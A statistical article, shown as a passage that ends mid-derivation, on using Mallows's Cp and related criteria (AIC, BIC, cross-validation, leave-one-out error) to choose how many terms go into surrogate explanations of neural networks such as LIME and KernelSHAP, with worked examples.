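# Mallows's Cp as a criterion for choosing sparse surrogate explanations of neural networks

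## Surrogate explanations and how Mallows's Cp is calculated

Mallows's Cp is a statistic for comparing regression models of different sizes. It combines a model's squared error on the data with its number of coefficients, so a low value means the model fits well with few coefficients. In *Some Comments on C P*, Mallows (1973) traced the idea to conversations with the statistician Cuthbert Daniel around Christmas 1963, and chose the letter C in Daniel's honour.

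A surrogate explanation, or surrogate, is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a neural network so that people can read it in the network's place. For example, a linear formula with six terms may stand in for a network with millions of weights. Whoever builds a surrogate has to decide how many terms to allow. Statisticians have faced much the same decision in regression for decades, and Cp is one of their older methods for making it. Nobody seems to have proposed Cp by name for choosing the size of a surrogate, so the case for or against it has to rest mostly on the formula and on what researchers know about surrogates.

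### Global and local surrogates

Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, trace surrogate explanations back to Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, who in 1996 extracted decision trees from trained networks. Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, describe similar work outside machine learning by Wagner, who in 1995 randomly perturbed the parameters of optimisation problems, solved each version, and fitted a linear regression to the answers. Both methods let a person reason directly with a simple model instead of querying the complicated one, which is the advantage *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives for surrogates in general.

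Craven and Shavlik's trees were global surrogates, meant to match the network over its whole range of inputs. A local surrogate only has to match it near one chosen input. Global surrogates can smooth away distinct regimes, according to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026). Suppose a network that scores loan applications responds to income differently for students and pensioners. A single global formula would blend the two responses. A local formula fitted around a particular student would avoid this, but it may be useless for anybody else.

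The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. For a piece of text it works like this:

1. Rewrite the input as a list of parts that a person would recognise. For text these are the distinct words, each marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. (For images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.)
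2. Perturb the input by deleting random selections of words, which produces many variants of the original.
3. Run each variant through the network and record the output, for instance the probability of one class. An input together with the output that the network returns for it is a query.
4. Weight each query by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/w²), where D is the distance from the original and w is a width that the user sets.
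5. Select a small number of words with the Lasso, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then estimate the coefficients of the selected words by least squares.

The output is a short list of words with positive or negative coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The classifier was a support vector machine, but LIME uses only inputs and outputs, so it also works on neural networks. For one post, the words behind the prediction were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

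The last step matters most here because it is an ordinary regression problem. LIME's default software uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients, but *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) sets the default penalty to zero and still recovers meaningful results. So a tool built for least squares, such as Cp, is at least suited to this type of problem.

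### Fidelity against length

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures lack of fidelity as the average of (g(X) − f(X))², where f is the network, g is the surrogate and X is drawn from the distribution of inputs the user cares about. Others report R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, an R² of 1 is a perfect local match, and a negative value means that predicting a constant would have been more accurate.

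The definition includes the phrase "on a stated set of inputs" because how well a surrogate matches the network depends on which inputs are used to compare them. Burger fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small network and found a mean squared disagreement of 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods. Close to the points themselves, where a local explanation should be most accurate, the disagreement was 0.1094, about twice as large.

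Fidelity also compares a surrogate only with the network it explains, so a surrogate that copies the network's mistakes can still have high fidelity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to regression networks and found that several with high fidelity predicted the real data worse than linear models trained directly on that data.

Adding a term to a least-squares surrogate can never reduce its fidelity on the queries used to fit it, because the fitting procedure could always set the new coefficient to zero. In practice, the fit nearly always improves slightly. Choosing a surrogate by its fidelity on those queries therefore always favours the longest one available. But Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even if they can inspect every coefficient.

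The usual way to express this conflict is to minimise a sum, (loss of fidelity) + λ × (complexity), and versions of it appear in both *Context-Adaptive Inference* and Ribeiro and colleagues' paper. The result depends on λ, which sets how much fidelity a term must add to be worth including. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided choosing λ by capping the number of words at a constant. Cp is interesting here because it sets a definite threshold. A term is worth including if it reduces the squared error by more than 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the random errors in the data.

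### Where the formula comes from

Take n observations. Each response yᵢ is the sum of an expected value μᵢ, which depends on the inputs, and a random error εᵢ with mean zero and variance σ². A model with p terms, counting the intercept, produces fitted values ŷᵢ by least squares. A good model has fitted values close to μᵢ. Being close to yᵢ is less valuable, since yᵢ includes an error that would come out differently if someone collected the data again. Mallows accordingly judged a model by its scaled sum of squared errors,

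J = (1/σ²) Σ (ŷᵢ − μᵢ)²

Nobody can compute J, because nobody knows the μᵢ. But its expected value has a simple form:

E(J) = p + B/σ²

B is the squared bias, summed over the observations. It measures how far the true means lie from the closest fit these p terms could produce. The p comes from variance. Least squares projects the n responses onto a p-dimensional space. The errors have variance σ² in every direction, so the projected errors have total variance pσ², and dividing by σ² leaves p. Adding a term raises the variance part by 1 and either reduces B or leaves it unchanged.

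The residual sum of squares, RSS, is observable, and the same B turns up in its expectation:

E(RSS) = (n − p)σ² + B

Whatever the model cannot represent stays in the residuals, along with the errors in the n − p directions that the fit did not use. Dividing by σ² gives n − p + B/σ². The target is p + B/σ². To get from one to the other, subtract n and add 2p:

Cp = RSS/σ̂² − n + 2p

The hat on σ̂² marks it as an estimate. It is normally the RSS of the largest model under consideration, called the reference model, divided by the difference between n and that model's number of terms.

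The penalty is 2p, even though the variance is only p, because it has to correct for two effects. Each term absorbs σ² of random error on average, which lowers the residual sum of squares by σ² and raises the total squared error of the fitted values, as estimates of the true means, by the same amount.

Liang, in *STAT542 Appendix for Subset Selection (Week 2)*, derives an equivalent criterion from prediction error. The expected squared error in predicting a second set of responses at the same inputs, with fresh errors, is nσ² + B + pσ². The expected RSS on the original data is nσ² + B − pσ². The difference is 2pσ², so RSS + 2pσ² estimates prediction error. For a given σ², this estimate ranks models exactly as Cp does, since Cp only divides it by σ² and subtracts n.

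A less familiar part of Mallows's paper is relevant to local surrogates. J sums the errors at the inputs in the data, but Mallows noted that an analyst may care about a different region. He gave a version of Cp that describes that region with a weight function and replaces the count p with a quantity that depends on the weights. In the limit, the region can shrink to a single point. The original theory therefore has a counterpart to Burger's distinction between the inputs used to fit a surrogate and the inputs used to judge it, although the plain formula above does not include it.

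### What has to be true

The derivation treats the inputs as fixed, and Mallows said that they are not a random sample. Cp therefore estimates the error on new responses at the old inputs, which is the main conclusion of the University of Michigan's *Mallow's Cp derivation*. Error at new inputs tends to be larger. Efron (1986), in *How Biased is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?*, compared the two in a small simulation with 20 data points per trial and found that prediction was usually worse at new inputs, because the original inputs lie nearer to the data used to fit the model.

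The errors must also be uncorrelated and have the same variance. The step where p terms absorb pσ² of error uses both conditions. If the variance differed between observations, the absorbed amount would be a sum of the observations' variances, each weighted by that observation's influence on the fit, and in general no single σ² multiplied by p would equal it.

Liang notes that the 2pσ² correction holds even if the true means are not a linear function of the terms. But Cp also needs an estimate of σ², which comes from the reference model. If that model cannot represent the true means, its residuals contain misfit as well as random error, and σ̂² is too large on average. Efron therefore says that the statistician has to name a space of models guaranteed to contain the true means, and he notes that cross-validation does not require this. The statistician cannot check the guarantee from the same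 regression output.

Normally distributed errors are not on the list. Mallows needed them only later, to work out how much Cp varies by chance.

### Degrees of freedom

So far the penalty has come from counting terms in a least-squares fit. Efron derived it more generally, starting from the fact that a model's error on its training data underestimates its error on new data. In his example, a logistic regression used distance to predict whether a professional football player's 100 field-goal attempts succeeded. It got 31 of the kicks wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate of 0.310 was too low by only 0.012. When the same two-parameter model was fitted to a random 20 of the kicks, its error rate was 0.400 and the estimated shortfall rose to 0.066, because two parameters can fit the noise in 20 kicks much more closely than the noise in 100.

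For squared error the result is short enough to prove here, following Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*. Let yᵢ* be a fresh response at the same input as yᵢ. Since yᵢ* played no part in the fit, its expected squared distance from ŷᵢ is σ² + E(μᵢ − ŷᵢ)². For the original yᵢ the same expansion has one more piece, −2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), because the fitted value partly follows the response it is trying to match. Subtract one from the other and sum over the observations:

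expected error on fresh responses − expected RSS = 2 Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Nothing in this argument mentions terms, or linearity, or least squares. It applies to any procedure that turns responses into fitted values. Statisticians define the degrees of freedom of a procedure as

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

a definition that *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) credits to Efron and to Hastie and Tibshirani. The optimism is then 2σ² × df.

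df measures how strongly the fitted values follow the observed responses. A model that predicts the overall average everywhere has df of 1, because each of the n responses moves its own fitted value by 1/n. A model with as many terms as observations reproduces every response exactly and has df of n. Least squares with p terms chosen before anyone looks at the responses has df of p. Substituting p for df in the optimism formula gives 2pσ², which is Mallows's penalty. The 2p in Cp is therefore a special case of 2 × df, and it is correct when df equals p.

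Ridge regression shrinks its coefficients, so each term fits the data somewhat less closely than in least squares and contributes only a fraction of a degree of freedom. Mallows's paper covers this case with a version of the statistic that replaces p with the sum of these fractions. Strictly, an analyst who kept LIME's default ridge penalty would need that version.

### A worked example: thirteen batches of cement

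Textbooks often illustrate Cp with a small data set on the heat that cement gives off as it hardens. For each of 13 batches, researchers recorded the heat in calories per gram and the percentages of four ingredients: tricalcium aluminate (x1), tricalcium silicate (x2), tetracalcium aluminoferrite (x3) and dicalcium silicate (x4). x1 and x3 are strongly correlated, as are x2 and x4, so some of the four are probably redundant. The figures below are from Penn State's course notes page *Best Subsets Regression, Adjusted R-Sq, Mallows Cp*. The residual standard error is the square root of RSS/(n − p).

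| Ingredients in the model | p | Residual standard error | R² (%) | Cp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x4 | 2 | 8.9639 | 67.5 | 138.7 |
| x2 | 2 | 9.0771 | 66.6 | 142.5 |
| x1, x2 | 3 | 2.4063 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| x1, x4 | 3 | 2.7343 | 97.2 | 5.5 |
| x1, x2, x4 | 4 | 2.3087 | 98.2 | 3.0 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 4 | 2.3232 | 98.2 | 3.0 |
| all four | 5 | 2.4460 | 98.2 | 5.0 |

The reference model is the one with all four ingredients, so σ̂² = 2.4460² ≈ 5.98. For the model with x1 and x2, RSS is (13 − 3) × 2.4063² ≈ 57.9. Then

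Cp = 57.9/5.98 − 13 + 2 × 3 ≈ 9.7 − 7 = 2.7

For the full model RSS is 47.86, and Cp = 47.86/5.98 − 13 + 10 = 5.

Going from two ingredients to four lowers RSS from 57.9 to 47.86, or by about 1.7σ̂². The penalty for two extra terms is 4, so Cp rises by 2.3. Adding x4 alone achieves nearly all of that reduction in RSS, but the penalty of 2 is still slightly larger than the improvement. Adjusted R², a milder correction for model size, picks x1, x2 and x4 because it improves whenever a new term removes more than roughly one σ̂² of squared error, while Cp requires more than two.

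Dropping from two ingredients to one raises Cp from 2.7 to 138.7, and almost all of the increase is bias.

### Reading a Cp-plot

Mallows intended Cp to be read from a plot. The analyst plots Cp against p for every candidate model, or for the better ones if there are too many, and draws the line Cp = p. If a model has all the terms it needs, B is zero, so the formula for E(J) reduces to p and Cp should be close to p. Models well above the line are missing important terms. Models near it are adequate, and among those a lower Cp means a smaller total error.

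The reference model always falls on the line Cp = p, because σ̂² is estimated from its own residuals, which makes RSS/σ̂² equal to n − p. The full cement model's Cp of 5.0 is therefore no evidence that the model is good.

Points can also fall below the line, as the x1, x2 model does with a Cp of 2.7 against 3. UT Austin's *Selecting Terms*, another set of course notes, attributes such values to sampling variation and adds that Cp can even be negative.

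Adding a useless term raises Cp by about 1 on average, because the penalty increases by 2 while the term fits about one σ² of random error, which lowers Cp by about 1. Adequate models with more and more useless terms therefore climb along the diagonal of the plot. If three variables are highly correlated and about equally related to the response, any two can be dropped without much harm, but dropping all three makes the fit much worse, so the diagonal has gaps. Mallows also plotted a case in which two variables have no effect separately but a large effect together. The plot reveals the pair because Cp stays high with either variable and drops sharply with both, whereas a procedure that adds one variable at a time might never reach it.

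Mallows wanted his calculations to "give pause" to anyone who reads meaning into differences of a few units of Cp or less, and he did not endorse just choosing the model with the lowest value. In the cement data, the model with x1 and x4 has a Cp of 5.5 against a p of 3, which looks poor next to 2.7. But with normal errors and only 8 degrees of freedom for estimating σ², Mallows's formulas imply that an adequate three-term model would have a Cp at least that high about one time in six.

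## The case for Cp: a surrogate is a regression on a limited number of queries

Nobody can query a network on every possible input. Deleting words from a newsgroup post with 40 distinct words can produce about 1.1 trillion versions, and LIME might run a few thousand of them through the network. A second run would draw different versions and return somewhat different coefficients. A surrogate with more terms has more of these unstable coefficients, and a reader can't tell from the formula which ones would stay about the same in another run.

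This is close to the problem that Cp addresses. The penalty charges each term for the error that comes with estimating its coefficient, and calculating it takes only the queries already in hand. (The argument treats the luck of which queries came up as if it were random error in the responses, a step that needs its own defence.)

Mallows showed that when the features are uncorrelated, minimising Cp means keeping every term with t² above 2, where t is the coefficient divided by its standard error. Suppose someone builds a surrogate by deleting each word with probability one half, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the probability scale. The standard error of a word's coefficient is then about 0.2/√n, where n is the number of queries, so Cp keeps a word if its coefficient is larger than about 0.28/√n. That cutoff is 0.028 with 100 queries, 0.009 with 1,000 and 0.003 with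 10,000. A word that shifts the predicted probability by two percentage points would usually be dropped with 100 queries but kept with 1,000 or more.

A fixed cap on the number of words can't adapt in this way. A ten-word surrogate fitted to 100 queries may include words whose coefficients are mostly chance, while one fitted to 10,000 may leave out words whose effects are well measured. But if many words have small effects, a surrogate chosen by Cp keeps growing as queries accumulate, and may become longer than a reader will tolerate.

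Cp also needs fewer queries, because the analyst doesn't have to hold any back for testing. This can matter because evaluating the model on altered inputs is typically the part of the surrogate method KernelSHAP that takes the most computation, according to *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024). Cp reduces other computation too, since criteria of its type need one pass through the candidate models, while cross-validation with k folds needs k + 1, according to *Linear Models* in the user guide for scikit-learn, a popular Python library.

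For plain least squares, Cp saves little computation over leave-one-out cross-validation. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each observation from a model fitted to all the others, but *Prediction Errors for Penalized Regressions based on Generalized Approximate Message Passing* (Sakata, 2022) gives the standard proof that a single fit is enough. The analyst divides each residual by one minus that observation's influence on its own fitted value, then averages the squares.

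Sakata also explains when leave-one-out error and the simpler criteria should agree. There must be many more observations than coefficients, so that removing one observation barely changes the fit, and the candidate models must include the true one. Surrogates usually meet the first condition easily, with perhaps 2,000 queries for 14 features. The second condition is much less likely to hold, because networks are rarely linear.

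### Judging a surrogate near one input

LIME's distance weights have a counterpart in the version of Cp that Mallows gave for a region of interest. It starts from a function w(x) that is large where accuracy matters, and collects the weights in a matrix,

Λ = ∫ x xᵀ w(x) dx

Here x is a column of feature values, with a 1 at the top for the intercept. Let β̂ be the coefficients of the reference model, and β̂_P the coefficients of a smaller model P, with zeros for the terms it omits. The squared gap between the two models' predictions, added up over the region, is (β̂_P − β̂)ᵀΛ(β̂_P − β̂). Both sets of coefficients contain estimation error, so this gap is not a clean measure of the smaller model's bias. Correcting for the error, by the same steps that lead to ordinary Cp, gives

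C*_P = (β̂_P − β̂)ᵀ Λ (β̂_P − β̂) / σ̂² − V*_K + 2V*_P

V*_P is the trace of Λ(X_PᵀX_P)⁻, where X_P holds the data on the terms in model P. It measures the variance of that model's predictions over the region, in units of σ². V*_K is the same quantity for the reference model. If the region is the original data, Λ equals XᵀX, V*_P equals p, and the formula reduces to ordinary Cp. If the region is a single point x, Λ is xxᵀ, and Mallows noted that the statistic is then equivalent to one David Allen proposed in 1971.

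Much of this carries over to LIME. LIME's distance weights can serve as w, in which case Λ is the sum of wᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ over the queries. The penalty for a term then depends on how much its estimation error affects predictions near the explained input, which are presumably what the user of a local surrogate cares about.

The fitting step does not carry over. In Mallows's version the analyst fits by ordinary least squares and uses the weights only to judge the result, while LIME uses them in the fit as well. The covariance definition of degrees of freedom still gives the right penalty for a weighted fit. If all the responses have the same error variance, the weighted error on fresh responses exceeds the weighted RSS by 2Σ wᵢCov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) on average. For features unrelated to the weights, this comes to about

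2pσ² × Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ

Putting the weighted residuals straight into the ordinary Cp formula gives too small a penalty unless the weights are all equal. The estimate of σ² comes out near σ²Σwᵢ/n, so the penalty is about 2pσ² × Σwᵢ/n. The correct penalty is larger by a factor of nΣwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)².

The factor can be large. If 100 of 1,000 queries have a weight of 1 and the other 900 have a weight of 0.01, the weights sum to 109 and their squares sum to about 100, so the correct penalty is 8.4 times the one that ordinary Cp would apply. Ordinary Cp would let in far too many terms because it is calculated with 1,000 queries when the effective number is about 119. This correction follows from the covariance formula, but neither LIME nor Mallows's paper includes it, so anyone using Cp with a narrow LIME neighbourhood would have to add it.

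### AIC and BIC

The closest thing to Cp in existing surrogate software is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC. scikit-learn defines it, along with the Bayesian information criterion, BIC, as

AIC = −2 log L̂ + 2d

BIC = −2 log L̂ + d log n

L̂ is the model's maximum likelihood, meaning the highest probability (or probability density) it can assign to the observed responses, and d is its number of parameters. Lower values of both criteria are better. They differ only in the penalty per parameter, which is 2 for AIC and log n for BIC.

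For a linear model with normal errors of variance σ², the formula for AIC becomes

AIC = n log(2πσ²) + RSS/σ² + 2d

Cp is RSS/σ² − n + 2p. If AIC's d and Cp's p count the same terms and σ² is the same in both formulas, AIC minus Cp is n log(2πσ²) + n. This difference is the same for every candidate model, so AIC with a fixed variance ranks candidates exactly as Cp does. According to scikit-learn, the two are equivalent only up to a constant and a multiplicative factor. The factor arises because some writers, including Sakata, express Cp in units of squared error. Sakata shows that dividing this form by σ² turns it into AIC.

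The fixed variance is essential. Many statistics programs instead estimate the variance separately for each candidate model, which turns AIC into n log(RSS) + 2d plus a constant. In the cement data, this version gives 58.8 for the model with x1 and x2 and 58.3 for the model with x1, x2 and x4, so it ranks the larger model higher, while Cp ranks the smaller one higher. The margins are tiny, but an analyst who reports "AIC" should say which version they used.

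BIC is much stricter than Cp or AIC. With 1,000 queries, its penalty is 6.9 per term. When features are uncorrelated and σ² is well estimated, Cp and AIC keep a useless term about 16% of the time (a figure Mallows calculated), while BIC keeps one less than 1% of the time. In the word-deletion example with 1,000 queries, switching to BIC raises the smallest coefficient kept from 0.009 to about 0.017.

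### How LassoLarsIC chooses a model

A list of 40 words has 2⁴⁰ subsets, so nobody calculates AIC for all of them. scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.LassoLarsIC* documents a routine that compares a much shorter list. It works in four steps:

1. Trace the lasso path. The lasso minimises squared error plus α times the sum of the absolute coefficients. When α is large enough, every coefficient is zero. As α falls, features enter one after another, and sometimes one leaves again. An algorithm called least angle regression finds the values of α at which these changes happen, which gives a sequence of candidate models.
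2. Count the nonzero coefficients in each candidate, and use that count as its degrees of freedom.
3. Estimate σ² by fitting ordinary least squares to all the features and dividing the RSS by n minus the number of coefficients. (This fails if there are more features than queries, in which case the user has to supply a value.)
4. Calculate AIC or BIC for each candidate with that σ², and keep the one with the lowest value.

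With AIC, steps 3 and 4 are the same as Mallows's procedure. The full least-squares fit is the reference model, and its residuals determine the penalty per term for every candidate.

Sakata reports the known result that the number of nonzero coefficients, used in step 2, is the correct count of the lasso's degrees of freedom. The lasso uses the responses to choose features, which normally adds degrees of freedom, but it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which removes some, and the two effects balance. This holds only for the shrunken coefficients. If an analyst picks features with the lasso and then re-estimates their coefficients by least squares, the shrinkage is lost and the count is too low for the final surrogate.

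### How KernelSHAP used AIC

KernelSHAP is a local surrogate method in the SHAP software library. The documentation for another implementation, Captum's *KernelShap*, describes it as LIME with a particular loss function, weighting and regularisation. These settings make the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payout (here, the prediction) among the players who earned it (the features). A feature's Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the output changes when that feature joins each possible subset of the others.

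For each subset that it evaluates, KernelSHAP keeps those features at their actual values, replaces the rest with values from a background data set, and averages the model's outputs. It then regresses the averages on indicators for which features were present. With M features in total, a subset of size s gets the weight

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The smallest and largest subsets get the most weight. If the regression includes every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Otherwise they are estimates, and Olsen and Jullum note that the estimates differ from one run to the next.

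The averages can add a second source of error. In their simulations, Olsen and Jullum approximated each subset's value from 5,000 random draws of the missing features. Fresh draws would give a slightly different response for the same subset. This is random error in the sense that Cp assumes, although its variance shrinks with more draws and may differ between subsets. Averaging over a fixed background data set produces no such error if the network is deterministic.

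SHAP lets the user shorten the resulting list of features by asking for a fixed number, setting the lasso penalty directly, or having AIC or BIC choose it. *Compare the three regularization choices in original repo*, a developer's note on the library by Geada, lists LassoLarsIC among the routines behind these options. For years the default was another setting, "auto", which applied AIC if the queries covered less than 20% of the possible subsets and no penalty otherwise.

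The default budget for M features is 2M + 2,048 subsets, so the number of features determines whether AIC applies. The subset counts below exclude the empty and full sets, which KernelSHAP always includes.

| Features | Possible subsets | Default budget | Largest share covered | Old "auto" setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2,046 | 2,070 | 100% | no penalty |
| 12 | 4,094 | 2,072 | 51% | no penalty |
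| 13 | 8,190 | 2,074 | 25% | no penalty |
| 14 | 16,382 | 2,076 | 13% | AIC |
| 20 | 1,048,574 | 2,088 | 0.2% | AIC |

This rule penalized terms roughly when the case for Cp calls for a penalty, though SHAP's developers may not have had that argument in mind. With 11 features, the default budget is enough to evaluate every subset, so a second run would return the same coefficients and a penalty for unstable ones would have nothing to correct. No sampling is required in this situation, according to the documentation for *kernelshap*, a version of the method in R, and the standard errors are then all zero, according to release notes from ModelOriented, which distributes the package. With 20 features, the regression uses one subset in 500, and the coefficients depend heavily on which subsets were sampled.

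The rule was crude, though. Sampling error doesn't vanish at 20% coverage, so the 13-feature surrogate still had some, but the rule applied no penalty for it. The rule also measured coverage by counting subsets, ignoring their weights. With 14 features, the 210 subsets of sizes 1, 2, 12 and 13 are 1.3% of the total but carry 52% of the regression weight. The default budget always includes all 210 under the selection procedure that Olsen and Jullum found in version 0.46.0 of the library. Coverage by weight was therefore above 50% when the rule treated coverage as poor. A better rule would probably track the share of weight still unsampled and raise the penalty gradually.

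Repeated draws could also distort the penalty. If every row entered the regression twice, the differences in RSS between models would double but σ̂² would hardly change, so the penalty of 2 per term would have half the effect. According to Olsen and Jullum, the library avoids this by keeping one copy of each sampled subset and recording the repeats as extra weight. The weights are still unequal, but this problem is milder here than with a narrow LIME neighbourhood. In their example with 10 features and 100 subsets, each of the 20 smallest and largest subsets has a weight of 0.0196, and the other 80 average 0.0076.

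SHAP's developers had long wanted to drop the rule. A tutorial for Contextual AI, another explanation library, reproduces a SHAP warning that version 0.29 would replace the conditional use of AIC with a fixed ten features. The default did not change until version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* date to 5 March 2025. The notes for that version mention neither the change nor a reason for it. The developers may have thought that users prefer explanations of a predictable length, but this is a guess. SHAP still offers AIC as an option, and the documentation for Alibi, a separate library, gives the old 20% rule as its default.

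The new default keeps at most ten features, so it uses a different criterion from the old one. With 11 features and every subset evaluated, it discards a feature whose Shapley value the regression would have given exactly. With 200 features and about 2,400 queries, it keeps ten whether the data can support three or thirty. A limit of ten makes sense as a judgment about how much people will read, but it doesn't depend on how well the queries determine each coefficient.

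## The case for testing on new queries and letting the reader set the size

Mallows needed a formula because regression data are usually scarce. The cement researchers had 13 batches and could not easily have mixed a thousand more to check a two-ingredient model. An analyst studying a network can usually test a surrogate by running the network on new inputs and comparing the outputs. On this view, the analyst should measure fidelity directly and choose the number of terms based on what the reader can use.

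### Measuring fidelity on fresh queries

The analyst draws m new inputs from the region of interest, runs both the network and the surrogate on each, and averages the squared disagreements. This average is an unbiased estimate of the surrogate's error over the whole region, including new inputs, which Cp does not cover. It needs no σ², reference model or count of degrees of freedom. It also works however the analyst found the surrogate, whether by the lasso or by trial and error, as long as the new queries were not used in the search.

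If the disagreements are roughly normal, the standard error of their mean square over m fresh queries is √(2/m) times the mean square, or 4.5% for 1,000 queries and 1.4% for 10,000.

Deciding whether one small term is worth including takes more queries. In the earlier word-deletion example, with residuals of standard deviation 0.1, adding a word with coefficient β lowers the mean squared disagreement by β²/4. This improvement has a standard deviation of 0.1β across fresh queries. Its average reaches twice its standard error when m is about 0.64/β², which is 64 queries for a coefficient of 0.1 and 1,600 for a coefficient of 0.02. The coefficient reaches twice its standard error with 0.16/β² queries in the fit, so testing on fresh queries takes four times as many. If the network returns an output in a millisecond, the extra queries for a coefficient of 0.02 take about a second.

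### A fixed number of terms

LIME's user sets K, the maximum number of terms in an explanation, and *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives the default as six. A post with 40 distinct words has 3.8 million possible sets of six words, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-LASSO. It stops the lasso path when K features have entered and refits those K by least squares.

Once the user has fixed K, the penalty 2p is the same for every candidate of that size, so Cp ranks them by residual sum of squares alone. Setting K to six is a guess about readers that user studies could improve but calculations from residuals could not.

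When queries are few, a fixed cap can let words in by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, add queries instead of removing terms. The user picks K and an error rate α, and the algorithms keep sampling until a test confirms that each of the top K features outranks every feature outside the set. Repeating an ordinary significance test until it succeeds produces too many false positives, so one of the algorithms uses a sequential test that allows for repeated looks. In a demonstration on census income data, they set K to 5 and α to 0.1, so at least 90% of repeated runs should return the same five features. Sampling could go on for a very long time if the fifth and sixth features are nearly tied, though in that case the reader probably wouldn't care which one made the list.

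A stable list of K features can still be a poor match to the model. When Gaudel and colleagues applied LIME to a random forest that classified wines, the surrogates for two example wines accounted for at most 60% of the variation in the forest's outputs, whatever the width of the neighbourhood. At a very narrow width every coefficient was zero, because nearly all the weight fell on the wine itself. Anyone who fixes K should therefore also report fidelity on fresh queries. Better still, they could compute surrogates with one to about fifteen terms, measure each on the same fresh queries, and let the reader see how much fidelity each extra term adds.

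S-LIME, the method Gaudel and colleagues propose, would also make those queries more informative. It draws inputs from a narrow region and weights them equally, whereas LIME draws them widely and then gives most of them little weight. All 1,000 queries would then count fully, compared with about 119 in the earlier example of unequal weights. S-LIME doesn't work for text, because a word can't be partly deleted.

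### Cross-validation and BELLA

When the analyst has no new queries, five-fold cross-validation splits the existing ones into five parts, fits the surrogate to four, measures its error on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. The analyst does this for every candidate size and averages the five errors for each. These averages are uncertain and often differ little near the minimum, so the one-standard-error rule picks the simplest candidate whose average error is within one standard error of the lowest.

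Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, use this rule to build local linear surrogates for models that predict a number. BELLA takes a table of inputs with the model's recorded predictions and never queries the model. It sorts the rows by distance from the input to be explained and tries larger and larger neighbourhoods. In each neighbourhood it does the following:

1. Drop features that the other features predict almost perfectly.
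2. Choose the lasso penalty by five-fold cross-validation with the one-standard-error rule.
3. Refit the surviving features by ordinary least squares.

BELLA then keeps the neighbourhood with the highest lower confidence bound on a measure of agreement, which favours large neighbourhoods as well as accurate fits. For one telephone customer, a model predicted a commercial value of $551, and BELLA's four-feature surrogate predicted $557. The same surrogate also applied to 476 other customers.

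Radulovic and colleagues tested BELLA on a neural network for each of 12 data sets. They compared it with LIME, which they set to use the same number of terms, and with MAPLE, a local linear method that does little to limit the length of its explanations. The table shows results for four of the data sets. Error is the root mean squared difference between the explanation's predictions and the network's.

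| Data set | BELLA terms | BELLA error | LIME error | MAPLE terms | MAPLE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto MPG | 3.9 | 1.45 | 2.99 | 8.9 | 0.86 |
| Iranian Churn | 4.8 | 24.40 | 172.13 | 10.5 | 4.04 |
| Electrical | 9.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 12.0 | 0.01 |
| Superconductivity | 14.2 | 14.24 | 23.17 | 81.0 | 1.05 |

The comparison with LIME doesn't help much in choosing a length, because both methods used the same one. The comparison with MAPLE is more useful. On the superconductivity data, BELLA cut 81 terms to about 14, but the error was more than 13 times as large. Some readers would accept that and some wouldn't, and cross-validation can't determine which choice is right for a given reader. On the electrical data, BELLA kept an average of 9.4 of 12 features, which is hardly a short explanation. Like Cp, the one-standard-error rule tends to admit more terms as data accumulate, because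 the standard error shrinks. Cross-validation is a good way to estimate fidelity without new queries, but it doesn't account for the reader's limit on size. SHAP's newer default goes to the other extreme by fixing the number of features at ten.

### Leave-one-out error

For least squares, the single-fit shortcut for leave-one-out cross-validation, written as a sum over the queries, is

LOO = Σ [(yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)]²

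Here hᵢ is the amount by which the i-th fitted value moves when the i-th response rises by one unit. To see why this works, let ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ be the prediction for query i from a fit to all the others. Replace yᵢ with ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ and refit to all n queries. The new point lies exactly on the old surface, so the fit doesn't move. Now change the response back to yᵢ. The fitted value moves by hᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎), and rearranging gives

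yᵢ − ŷ₍₋ᵢ₎ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

The hᵢ add up to p. If they are all equal, each is p/n, and the leave-one-out error is RSS/(1 − p/n)². When p is small compared with n, this is close to

RSS + 2p × RSS/n

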